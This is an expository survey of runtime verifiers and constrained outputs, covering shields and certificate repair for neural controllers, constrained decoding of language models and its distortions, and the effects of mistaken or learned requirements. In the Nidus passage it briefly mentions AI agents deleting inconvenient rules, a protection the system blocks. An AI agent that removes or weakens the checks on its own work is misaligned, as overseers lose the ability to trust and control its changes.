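The surroundings can change too, for example when a new obstacle appears in a mine where a robot works every day. A shield then has to correct the controller each time the robot passes the obstacle. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing the system once instead.

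Their method starts from a controller with a barrier certificate, which proves that the system never becomes unsafe. The certificate is a function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- From any state x that is not unsafe, the controller's action leads to a state x′ with B(x′) ≤ λB(x), where λ is between 0 and 1.

If B(x) is zero or negative, the third property makes B(x′) zero or negative as well. B starts at or below zero, so it stays there and the system never reaches an unsafe state. A new obstacle invalidates the proof because B may be negative at the obstacle's location.

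The repair draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, it first looks for a new certificate by adjusting only the last layer of the network that computes B. This step is a linear program and takes 8 to 15 seconds. If it fails, the repair also adjusts the controller, and if that fails too, it retrains both the controller and the certificate for the box alone. It then checks that the old and new certificates fit together where the system enters and leaves the box.

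Lv and colleagues compared this method with a shield on four small simulated systems: two textbook examples called B1 and B2, a car that must climb out of a valley, and a pendulum. They added up to three obstacles to each system and ran each of the 12 settings 200 times. With three obstacles, the results were:

| System | Shield interventions | Shield's total time | Repair time | Shield's success rate | Runs until repair costs less |
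|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,354 | 573 s | 96 s | 97% | About 33 |
| B2 | 389 | 159 s | 115 s | 99% | About 146 |
| Car | 2,360 | 1,010 s | 379 s | 100% | About 75 |
| Pendulum | 5,789 | 1,841 s | 1,102 s | 100% | About 120 |

The last column can be calculated from the others if the shield takes equally long on every run. The repair method succeeded in every run and took less total time than the shield in all 12 settings. With 100 runs instead of 200, however, the shield would have taken less time in half of the settings. Lv and colleagues accept that their results show an advantage for repair when changes last, and that a shield suits obstacles that soon disappear.

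The repaired systems also earned a higher average reward in every setting. On B1 with three obstacles, the averages were 54.6 with repair and 51.3 with the shield. Across B1 and B2, the number of interventions in 200 runs ranged from 241 to 1,354, or roughly one to seven per run.

The shield's success rates of 97% and 99% correspond to six and two failed runs. It succeeded in every run of the other ten settings. Lv and colleagues don't explain the failures, and they define the success rate only as the share of successful runs, so in some failed runs the shield may have kept the system safe but prevented it from completing its task. Any collision would mean that an assumption behind the shield failed, because a correct model and an invariant safe set rule collisions out. For example, the third obstacle may have left states from which no action was safe. Frequent intervention alone probably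 didn't cause the failures, since the pendulum's shield intervened more than four times as often as B1's and never failed.

Repair needs a controller that already has a certificate, and often needs access to the controller's weights, while a shield can work without access to the controller's internals. Repair also takes time, so an operator would have to stop the system or use a shield to keep it safe in the meantime. The pendulum's first repair took 932 seconds. Retraining the whole controller and certificate is usually slower still, and finished within two hours in only three of 20 cases.

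### A shield on a live mobile network

The controller experiments described so far were simulations, but Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a form of shielding on a 5G network with 14 smartphones in an office building. Every half second, a controller divided the radio capacity among three groups of users with different needs. Lu and colleagues had replaced the original neural controller with a few short formulas that engineers can read, and these formulas sometimes gave poor or impossible divisions.

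The shield works in two stages. The first corrects any division that breaks a fixed rule, for example by scaling down shares that add up to more than the available capacity. In the second, a small neural network estimates the risk that the division will make users miss their targets for speed or delay. If the risk is high, the shield substitutes a past division that worked in the most similar recorded situation.

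| Controller | Reward | Missed speed targets | Missed delay targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller | 1.000 | 7.4% | 1.5% |
| Formulas, no shield | 0.622 | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| Formulas, fixed rules only | 0.752 | 6.8% | 10.7% |
| Formulas, risk estimate only | 0.763 | 12.0% | 5.9% |
| Formulas, both stages | 0.782 | 3.6% | 0.6% |

The complete shield raised the reward of the formulas by about a quarter. Correction can raise the reward here because missed targets reduce it, so meeting the requirement largely serves the controller's goal too. The shielded formulas also missed fewer targets than the neural controller, but earned less reward. Lu and colleagues don't report results for the neural controller with the same shield, a combination that might have kept the higher reward and missed fewer targets.

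Some targets were still missed with the shield in place, and the shield could not have guaranteed that all would be met. Whether a division of capacity meets the targets depends on later radio conditions, so no function c(x, u) can determine this in advance. The second stage relies on a learned estimate, which can be wrong.

### ShardNet and training through the safe set

A developer can also make the safe set part of the network and train the controller through it. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) does this for safe actions that fall into several separate regions, such as swerving left or right around an obstacle. Exact projection layers usually handle only a single convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. ShardNet uses a second neural network to estimate which region is closest to the proposed action, and moves the action to the nearest point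 in that region. A bad estimate may send the action to a more distant region, but the result is still safe.

Like a shield, ShardNet places no restrictions on the design of the base network, but it can't be added to a finished model because the developer must train the controller with the layer in place. Training this way keeps the controller safe at every stage, and the developer doesn't have to balance safety against performance in the loss.

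Chung and Kousik tested this on a double integrator, a simple system in which the controller sets the acceleration of a moving point. The controller had to imitate a target controller as closely as possible while keeping the point within two regions. Ordinary training reached a loss of 0.000008 but left many violations. Repairing the weights removed the violations but raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet had no violations and a loss of 0.3.

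The experiment omits the most relevant comparison, a verifier added to the ordinary controller after training. The loss is the average squared difference from the target controller's action, so the best safe action in any state is the one nearest to the target's. Because the ordinary controller already matches the target almost exactly, a verifier that replaced its unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones would come very close to the lowest loss possible for a safe controller. ShardNet's result shows an advantage over repairing the weights, but training through the layer could not have done noticeably better than such a verifier on this task. Training through the layer is more useful when the goal depends on an action's effects many steps later, because the safe action nearest to the proposed one may then be a poor choice.

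A second experiment shows that a controller's safety depends on the safe set it uses. Engineers often cannot calculate an invariant set for a complicated system, so they train a neural network to represent one. Chung and Kousik trained three such sets for the double integrator and formally verified two of them. They ran ShardNet controllers for ten steps from 3,000 starting points in each set. There were no violations on the verified sets. On the unverified set, 0.667% of the runs broke the safety constraints, and in 0.167% the system reached a state from which no action would keep it in the set.

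Verification can also make a safe set needlessly small, which forbids actions that are safe. An earlier method shrank the set whenever its approximate check could not rule out a violation. Chung and Kousik's method, ShardNet, first confirms each suspected violation with an exact check, and the resulting set was three times as large. The exact check scales poorly with the number of variables, and they have tested ShardNet only on small systems. ShardNet must also solve an optimization problem at every step. This problem has no solution when no safe action exists, so the system needs a backup controller for that case.

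## Experiments with language models

A language model resembles a controller because it writes one token at a time and each token affects what can follow. However, the requirement usually applies to the finished text, such as that a database query must be valid or that an answer must be in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs.

A text, even the 20-word caption in the earlier example, has far too many possible forms for a verifier to try one by one. Developers instead check the finished text and generate a new one if it fails, or exclude forbidden tokens while the model writes.

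### Retrying and masking

Retrying, or rejection sampling, treats the whole text as one output. The verifier checks the finished text, and the model starts again if the check fails. If a fraction P of the model's texts meet the requirement, this takes 1/P attempts on average. No fixed number of attempts guarantees success, so an operator who sets a limit also needs a "no answer" response. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) note in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that in many structured tasks fewer than 1% of texts pass, so each usable text takes more than 100 attempts on average.

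Masking, the usual form of constrained decoding, is the token filter that Kim's models rely on. A token is allowed if at least one valid text begins with everything written so far plus that token. The rule resembles a controller's safe set, because every allowed token leaves some way to continue. If p(s_t) is the probability the model gives to token s_t at step t, masking replaces it with

q(s_t) = p(s_t) / Z_t, if s_t is allowed

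q(s_t) = 0, if s_t is forbidden

The normaliser Z_t is the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. Dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1.

The model writes only one text this way, and that text meets the requirement if it ends. Parys and colleagues point out that it may not end, for example if the model keeps opening new brackets. Many practical checks are also weaker than the definition and let through tokens that lead to a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model that has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" has not yet broken the rule but has no sensible way to continue.

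### How masking changes the model's choices

Retrying and masking enforce the same requirement but produce different texts. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the text ends validly with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

| First token | Probability of a valid text, no verifier | Share with retrying | Share with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 14% | 60% |
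| B | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 86% | 40% |

Without a verifier, 42% of texts are valid, so retrying until a text is valid takes about 2.4 attempts on average. Retrying keeps the valid texts in their original proportions, 6 to 36. Masking changes nothing at the first step, because both A and B can still lead to a valid text, so Z_1 is 1. At the second step, masking forces a valid ending even if the model gave it a low probability, because the verifier only checks whether a valid ending exists.

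In general, masking divides the original probability of each valid text by the product of its normalisers. The text that starts with A has normalisers of 1 and 0.1, so its probability rises from 0.06 to 0.6. The text that starts with B has normalisers of 1 and 0.9, so its probability rises only from 0.36 to 0.4. Masking therefore favours texts where it had to remove the most probability from invalid alternatives. If every valid text had the same product, masking and retrying would give identical results.

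*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes how masking could lead a shop to recommend the less probable of two products. A customer wants soccer shoes, and the shop has used ones but no new ones. The model gives "used soccer shoes" a probability of 0.324 and "soccer gloves" only 0.06. But its most likely first word is "soccer", because "shoes" would probably come next, and the mask then leaves only "gloves". As a result, the shop recommends gloves 60% of the time and the used shoes 36% of the time.

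Retrying applies the strict correction of Wang and colleagues to whole texts instead of labels. It removes the forbidden texts and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Their proofs about strict correction therefore apply to retrying, but they apply to masking only where someone can show that the distortion it causes doesn't matter.

### Removing the distortion

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the exact remedy, which is to multiply each token's probability by the chance of a valid ending after that token and divide by the chance of a valid ending before it. For A this gives 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.42, or 14%, the same as with retrying. Nobody knows these chances for a real model, because computing them means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which Tuccio and colleagues call generally impractical.

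CARS, a method by Parys and colleagues, makes retrying more efficient. It lets the model write freely, but at each step it records every token that would have been invalid and subtracts the probability of those tokens from later attempts. In the example, one attempt that begins with A lowers A's weight from 0.6 to 0.06, and one that begins with B lowers B's from 0.4 to 0.36. After that, every attempt succeeds, and A and B appear in the right proportions. Earlier samples are also exact but take longer to obtain.

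They compared the methods on 1,034 questions that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to turn into database queries:

| Method | Correct queries | Texts generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Retrying | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

Removing the distortion gained about 5 percentage points here but required generating 11% more texts. More attempts are needed where valid texts are rare. To produce 100 valid XML files for testing a program, CARS needed 440 attempts, while plain retrying did not produce that many in 2,000. With some models, CARS also failed on one set of database test files. It does badly when a text can be invalid in many unrelated ways, because each failure then rules out very little.

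Another approach, sequential Monte Carlo, writes several texts in parallel. After each token it gives every partial text a weight based on Z_t, then tends to drop those with low weights and copy the others. If six of ten partial texts begin with A and four with B, the weights after the second step add up to 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 and 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, which restores the shares of 14% and 86%. Lipkin and colleagues tested a version with five parallel texts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

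| Task | No verifier | Masking | Retrying, 10 texts | Sequential Monte Carlo, 5 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Molecules (quality score) | 15.0% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 56.8% |

The correction made no difference for molecules, where the check allows a token only if a valid ending exists. It helped most with planning goals, where the check can miss dead ends. The method therefore helps in such tasks partly by escaping dead ends, as well as by restoring the right proportions. On database queries, the method took 5.3 seconds per question, compared with 1.1 for masking.

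The same paper makes masking faster. Instead of checking the whole vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens, the program draws one token and checks it. If the token fails, the program removes it and draws again. The resulting probabilities are the same as with a full mask. On a pattern-matching task, this cut the time per text from 6.9 seconds to 0.13 seconds, because the program typically had to check only two or three tokens per step.

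Ye and colleagues start from masked texts and accept each one with a probability equal to the product of its normalisers, which is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. This again gives 14% and 86%. The method takes 2.4 drafts on average, as many as plain retrying, but every draft is valid. If it reaches its limit without accepting a draft, it can still choose among several valid ones with only a small distortion.

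All these methods do extra work for each request. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) do most of it beforehand in *The Parser Already Knows*. They have the model write 1,000 texts without a mask, record which are valid, and fit a small statistical model that predicts the chance of a valid ending from the current position in the grammar and the candidate token. The program multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. An error in the estimate can distort the choice among allowed tokens, but it can't break the requirement because the program never readmits a forbidden token.

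Across 14 small grammars, the simpler version of this correction reduced the average divergence from the correct distribution from 0.165 with masking to 0.038. It took 2.5 seconds per text, against 3.0 for masking, probably because it avoided some of the long endings that masking forces. The results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking was still closest to the correct distribution on one. Özgü and colleagues measured only how well each method preserves the model's own probabilities, not whether the answers became more accurate.

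### Whether strict formats make models reason worse

Researchers also disagree about whether requiring a format makes a model less intelligent. The dispute began when *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. On reasoning tasks, the models usually did worst in JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON, and best when they could answer in ordinary language. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as the alternatives or better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

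Some of the loss had little to do with masking. When asked to join the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in its JSON responses, so it gave its answer before doing any working. In another test, Tam and colleagues used no mask and only told the model which format to use. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of school maths problems in ordinary text and 74.7% when told to use JSON, but only 49.3% when the instructions also specified the fields.

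Results for the newer GPT-4o mini suggest that enforcing a format can give better answers than only asking for it. The model's maths score was 94.6% in ordinary text, 87.2% when it was told to use a format, and 91.7% when the system enforced a JSON schema, which describes the required fields.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separately measured how asking for a format and masking affect accuracy, using six open models, four formats and three reasoning tasks. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the prompt alone.

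Masking caused some large losses that don't show in the average. On competition maths in JSON, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points without a mask and 22.8 with one. On maths in XML, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points without a mask and 59.4 with one. Lee and colleagues describe this as a fault specific to that model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better on average with a format than without one, whether or not a mask was used.

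Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, put more of the blame on masking. They argue that when Z_t is small, the mask forces the model to produce text it would otherwise hardly ever write, and that the damage builds up over many steps. They instead let the model write an unmasked draft first, then generate the masked answer with the draft in its context. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school maths from 15.2% to 39.0%, and the average across six models and four datasets from 32.9% to 43.5%.

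However, their worked example suggests a different cause. The model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON that has room only for the answer. It gives 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. The mask forces the same opening characters on every allowed reply, so their low probability affects all the replies equally and cancels out. Retrying until the model produced this JSON would give almost the same answers. The model lacks room to work out the problem, and the draft provides it. The gains may therefore come largely from the extra reasoning, although the comparison does not separate this from the effect on Z_t.

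Tam and colleagues also found that answering in ordinary language first and then converting the answer preserved nearly all of the accuracy, and Lee and colleagues report that this recovers most of the loss. The three papers therefore agree on this remedy, though they disagree about what causes the loss.

### Masking with the same prompt and format

Measuring the effect of the mask alone requires using the same prompt and expected format with and without it. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters for this comparison. Ten were used to solve the tasks, and the largest was used only to extract answers from other models' text. In every comparison the paper reports with the same prompt and format, decoding with the mask was at least as accurate as decoding without it.

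They also offer a proof. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning the model has already written, and Y* the true answer. Without a mask, the model gives Y* with probability P(Y* | x, R). With a mask, the probability is

P(Y* | x, R) / Z*

where Z* is the product of the normalisers along the true answer. No normaliser exceeds 1, so masking can't make the true answer less likely. It makes it more likely whenever the mask removes some token that the model might have written along the way. If the model gives the true answer 60% of the time and Z* is 0.8, masking raises this to 75%.

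The proof assumes that the mask allows the true answer and that the reasoning R is the same in both cases. The first assumption means that the noise rate is zero, and the elementary bound already implies that correction can't increase the error in that case. That bound also applies to most of these experiments, in which the model always chose the most probable token instead of sampling. Masking then leaves an allowed answer unchanged, because each of its tokens is still the most probable.

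Whether the first assumption holds depends on how researchers score the answers. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. Two common errors in their tests were JSON wrapped in code-block markers and JSON placed after a free-form explanation, though a person could easily read the answer in both. Lee and colleagues accept such answers when they can extract them. Under their scoring, a mask can block a response that would have counted as correct, so the losses they measured do not contradict the proof.

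The table shows some of Nguyen and colleagues' results. In the JSON columns, the model reasons inside a JSON field. In the text columns, it reasons in ordinary language and writes only the final answer in JSON, and the mask applies only to that answer.

| Task and model | JSON, no mask | JSON, mask | Text first, no mask | Text first, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6% | 63.4% | 68.8% | 75.8% |
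| School maths, Gemma2-9B | 0.0% | 86.7% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| School maths, Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2% | 91.9% | 90.4% | 93.9% |
| Last letters, Llama3-8B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Last letters, Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Last letters, Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

The largest gains come from how responses were scored. Without a mask, only 0.2% of Gemma2-9B's JSON responses to the maths problems were in the required format, so its score of zero does not measure its mathematical ability.

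Models often scored lower when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned in text, even with the mask on. Llama3-8B scored 2% in JSON and 71% in text. Qwen3-8B was an exception on the last-letters task. In another comparison on that task, Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.6% in plain text with no mask and 71.6% in masked JSON, although the JSON score varied widely across prompts. The proof doesn't rule out such losses, because the two formats have different prompts and lead to different reasoning.

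Most of the benefit in the text columns for the last-letters task comes from ruling out invalid answers rather than enforcing JSON. With four names, the answer must have four letters. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% with only the format enforced and 71.0% with the four-letter rule added. This gain of 17.4 percentage points is the largest that Nguyen and colleagues report for such a rule. The same rule added only 1 point for Qwen3.5-27B.

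In the reported cases, the model had already reasoned correctly and then copied the result badly. One response listed the letters o, y, a and a but gave the answer as "oya", which the mask changed to "oyaa". Another response put spaces between the letters. On school maths, the rule mainly turned answers such as 28.00 into 28. Such a mask is useful in a working system because it corrects slips in the final answer, but it doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

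Masking the reasoning itself had mixed effects. When Nguyen and colleagues forced each response to begin with "Let's think step by step", Qwen3.5-27B's score on a 2026 mathematics competition rose from 81.9% to 84.3%, while Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. The proof does not apply to this experiment because the constraint changes R.

Another experiment used a prompt that did not match the mask. The prompt asked for a film review to be labelled "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only other words, such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 92.6% when it could use the words the prompt asked for.

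### When the masked tokens make the choice

In generative retrieval, a model answers a search query by writing a document's identifier token by token. A mask restricts the model to identifiers in the current collection, so an operator can add or remove documents without retraining. This makes generative retrieval a natural use for a verifier added after training. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* that even a perfect model generally makes errors when masked this way.

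Their model has the exact relevance of every possible document to the query, but no information about which documents the collection contains. To choose the first token, it adds up, for each candidate token, the relevance of all possible documents whose identifiers start with it, including documents that aren't in the collection. The earlier example applies here if its valid endings stand for documents in the collection. Documents under A have 60% of the total relevance, but only a tenth of that belongs to documents in the collection. The masked model still picks A 60% of the time, although the correct share is 14%.

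Wu and colleagues measure the error at the first token by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the right shares and the masked ones. It is zero only if the same proportion of relevance is available under every allowed token. In the example it is 0.45. For a randomly chosen collection in which all documents are equally relevant, they prove a lower limit of about

0.05 / k^(r − 1)

where k is the number of different tokens and k^r the number of documents. With 256 tokens, the limit is 0.05 for a collection of 256 documents and only 0.0002 for one of 65,536, because chance differences between the branches even out. The limit rises when a few documents hold most of the relevance, as they do in most searches. In simulations of the most extreme cases, the divergence reached about 6.

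The same pattern appeared with 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a standard collection for testing search engines. The error fell quickly as the random sample of passages grew, and it was much larger when the sample favoured relevant passages. These tests relied on another model's relevance scores and measured the divergence at the first token, not how many searches failed. The practical loss could be small for a large collection.

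Nishino and colleagues found in 2024 that some loss functions preserve the relative error when constraints are added only at inference. Their finding concerns a verifier that compares complete outputs. Wu and colleagues present their result as a failure case for this finding, but the model's error comes from masking token by token, not from adding the constraint late. If the perfect retrieval model wrote whole identifiers and retried whenever a document was missing, it would choose among the available documents in exactly the right proportions.

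The retrieval result is also compatible with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. They prove that masking does better than no verifier, whereas Wu and colleagues compare masking with the best constrained model. Suppose the right text in the earlier example is the valid one that begins with B. The model produces it 36% of the time without a verifier, 40% with masking and 86% with retrying, so masking does better than no verifier but much worse than the best constrained model. If the right text is the valid one that begins with A, masking does best, producing it 60% of the time, compared with 14% for retrying. But if the model's probabilities are accurate, the first case will occur six times as often.

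The assumption that the reasoning is fixed separates the two results in practice. In the text-first experiments, the model has usually worked out its answer by the time the mask applies, and it gives the answer's first token a probability close to 1. Masking and retrying therefore give nearly the same result. A retrieval model writes nothing before the mask applies, so its first masked token already limits which documents it can return. A model is in much the same position when a JSON format requires it to answer immediately.

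A developer can therefore often avoid the distortion by letting the model reason freely and masking only the final answer. When the model has to make its choice while generating the masked tokens, as in retrieval, the developer can use a corrected sampling method or train the model with the mask in place. Wu and colleagues note that training the model on the same fixed collection it later searches would avoid the gap, and Kim's constraint-aware training relies on the same idea. However, a model trained this way has to be retrained when the collection changes, and avoiding that was the main reason for using a mask.

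## Studies of requirements that are incomplete, wrong or learned

A concurrent verifier enforces a mistaken requirement as strictly as a correct one. One example was the shield that still assumed good brakes after they had worn out. Requirements can also end up mistaken when someone writes the wrong rule, when a rule depends on the model it is supposed to check, when a program learns the rule from examples, or when a language model translates a written policy into logic.

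### How far a wrong requirement moves the answer

Patel and Damiano (2026), in *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models*, study this question for hidden Markov models, which are used to infer a sequence of unseen states from observations, such as a person's activities from the sensors in their home. Their method finds the most probable sequence that obeys the requirement, which amounts to applying the best-score repair rule to whole sequences.

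Let C be the set of sequences that the stated requirement allows, and T the set that the true requirement allows. Let μ be the probability that the model gives to a set of sequences before anyone imposes a requirement. Enforcing C removes the other sequences and rescales the rest, and enforcing T does the same with a different set. Patel and Damiano measure the gap between the two results by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For whole sequences, the gap is exactly

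1 − μ(C ∩ T) / max(μ(C), μ(T))

For the state at a single step, they prove that the gap is at most the relative mismatch between the two sets:

μ(C △ T) / max(μ(C), μ(T))

Here C △ T contains the sequences that one requirement allows and the other forbids. Suppose the true rule is that washing comes first, but someone has written that washing and cooking must both occur:

| Sequence | Model's probability | True requirement | Stated requirement |
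|---|---|---|---|
| Wash, cook | 0.50 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Wash, eat | 0.30 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Cook, wash | 0.15 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Eat, wash | 0.05 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Then μ(C) is 0.65, μ(T) is 0.80, and their intersection has measure 0.50. The gap for whole sequences is 1 − 0.50/0.80 = 0.375. The gap at a single step can be at most 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56. The actual gaps are 0.23 at the first step and 0.375 at the second.

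The limit for single steps is looser than necessary. If two distributions over sequences differ by 0.375, they differ by at most that much at any one step, and the exact formula never exceeds the relative mismatch. A developer can therefore use the first formula for both purposes.

If the stated requirement omits a rule but is otherwise correct, T lies inside C and both formulas reduce to 1 − μ(T)/μ(C). This is the share of the probability of C that the missing rule would have removed. The omission therefore does little harm when the model rarely breaks the missing rule.

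Unlike the noise rate, these formulas use only the model's own probabilities. They measure how far a wrong requirement moves the answer, but not whether the answer moves away from the truth. They also require knowing T, which a developer with a wrong requirement doesn't. Still, a developer who doubts one rule can compute the gap with and without it to see whether the doubt matters.

Patel and Damiano tested several kinds of mistake on 150 artificial sequences in which stage A had to come before stage B:

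| Requirement enforced | Steps labelled correctly | Sequences that obey the true requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 87.3% |
| Correct | 98.1% | 100% |
| Order of stages left out | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| A and B swapped | 92.8% | 0% |
| Contradictory | No output | 0% |

With A and B swapped, every sequence passed the check but was invalid, so the wrong rule did much worse than no rule. Accuracy per step fell by only about five percentage points, so a developer who watched only that figure could easily miss the problem. The contradictory requirement produced no output in any of the 150 attempts, which at least makes the mistake obvious.

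### Defects that no rule mentions

Correct requirements can still let serious defects through if they are incomplete. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that checks every change AI agents propose to a software project, and calls its checks "sound but not complete". In one example, a project's own four rules would accept a finished feature that has no tests, but a rule inherited from a library shared by several projects rejects it. The system still misses slower performance and mistakes in the rules themselves if no rule covers them.

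Nidus is meant to close such gaps by adding rules after failures. It doesn't let the number of rules fall, which keeps agents from deleting inconvenient ones. But it addresses only missing rules, and if someone marks a mistaken rule as permanent, the same protection makes that rule hard to correct.

Some defects are difficult to express as logical rules. If an airline cancelled all ten of its flights, the statement "some flights were cancelled" is true, but most readers would conclude that others flew. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that fact-checkers which test only whether a claim follows from true premises will systematically miss misleading claims. They suggest checking the logical component's conclusions with language models, which often draw the same unwarranted inferences as people.

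### A requirement that depends on the model's own answers

The robustness rule of Nishino and colleagues requires inputs close to a stored sample to get the same answer the model gives for that sample, so the verifier can spread the model's mistakes. If the model is wrong on the sample but right on all nearby inputs, correction makes the answers for those inputs wrong too.

The rule can also contradict itself. Suppose the model outputs 0 below 2.5 and 1 above it, the samples are at 2 and 3, and "close" means within 0.6. Inputs from 1.4 to 2.6 must then produce 0, and inputs from 2.4 to 3.6 must produce 1. No output can satisfy both requirements between 2.4 and 2.6, so the verifier has to reject those inputs.

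A developer can remove the overlap by defining "close" as within 0.4, but this leaves a gap from 2.4 to 2.6 in which a tiny change to the input can still change the answer. Adding more samples cannot close this gap, because any chain of overlapping neighbourhoods from an input with answer 0 to an input with answer 1 would include two that overlap but require different answers. Any model that gives both answers on a continuous range of inputs has a boundary between them, and near it the verifier must either reject inputs or allow small input changes to change the answer.

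The proofs treat c as a fixed function of the input and output. The function is still fixed if the developer trains the model first and then stores its answers at the samples, so the guarantees for verifiers added after training apply wherever an allowed output exists.

The proof that correction adds no complexity does not cover training with the robustness rule in place. It represents the verifier as one function b, the same for every model in the class, but under this rule c changes whenever the model does, so each model has its own b. A contrived example shows that the result itself can fail. Suppose the models in a class agree everywhere except at 100 samples, where each model can give any combination of two labels. The training set has one example close to, but not exactly on, each sample. Before correction, all the models give the same answers on the training set, so they have no capacity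 to fit noise there. Correction copies each model's answers from the samples to the nearby training examples, so for any labelling of the training set with those two labels, some corrected model fits it. The developer can avoid this by fixing the samples' answers before training, for example by asking people to label them.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Nobody can write an exact rule for whether a reply is rude or a travel plan is reasonable. A developer can instead train a checker on examples, but the checker will make mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs break the requirement, and the checker catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 2% of the acceptable outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the checker catches 450 of the 500 violations and misses 50, so 0.5% of all outputs are violations that get through. It also raises 190 false alarms, so the verifier needlessly changes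 1.9% of all outputs. Only 450 of the verifier's 640 interventions, or about 70%, are warranted.

The share of warranted interventions, called precision, depends heavily on how often the model misbehaves. The share of violations caught, called recall, is 90% in every row of this table:

| Violation rate | Violations caught, per 10,000 outputs | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
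| 5% | 450 | 50 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 200 | 4% |

A verifier that was worth using on one model may therefore do more harm than good on a more reliable successor. At a violation rate of 0.1%, the verifier alters about 200 acceptable outputs for every nine bad ones it stops. This may be worthwhile if a violation could kill someone and an altered output would only annoy a customer.

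Retrying makes a checker's misses more important. Suppose that, for some difficult request, every answer the model writes breaks the requirement. The checker misses 10% of violations, so if its misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that it accepts a violating answer within ten attempts, whereas an exact verifier would reject all ten.

### Learning a checker that never accepts a false answer

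In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples it takes to learn a reliable checker of step-by-step solutions. They assume that the learning algorithm chooses from a known set of candidate checkers, one of which is perfect.

Their easiest goal is a checker that is right on most solutions drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Each training example is a solution labelled with its first wrong step, if it has one. For n candidates, it is enough to see

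(1/ε)(log n + log(1/δ))

labelled solutions to keep the error rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With a million candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 1,700. But the guarantee fails once a model starts revising its solutions in response to the checker. The revised solutions come from a different distribution, and the checker's own feedback caused the change.

A stronger kind of checker accepts no faulty solution, however the model arrived at it, on all but a small share ε of problems. To learn one, Balcan and colleagues assume that the learner can see every correct solution to each training problem and that only finitely many different steps are possible. The learner can then construct its own faulty examples by replacing one step of each correct solution with every possible wrong one. The same formula as before now gives the number of training problems instead of solutions,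 so about 1,700 problems are enough. If a problem has only one correct solution, a program can even use this checker to find it, by trying every possible first step until the checker accepts one, then doing the same for the second step, and so on.

Most problems have too many correct solutions to list. When the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, Balcan and colleagues' method keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all of these examples, and approves a new solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect candidate accepts every correct solution, so the method never eliminates it. It also rejects every faulty solution, so the method never approves one on any problem.

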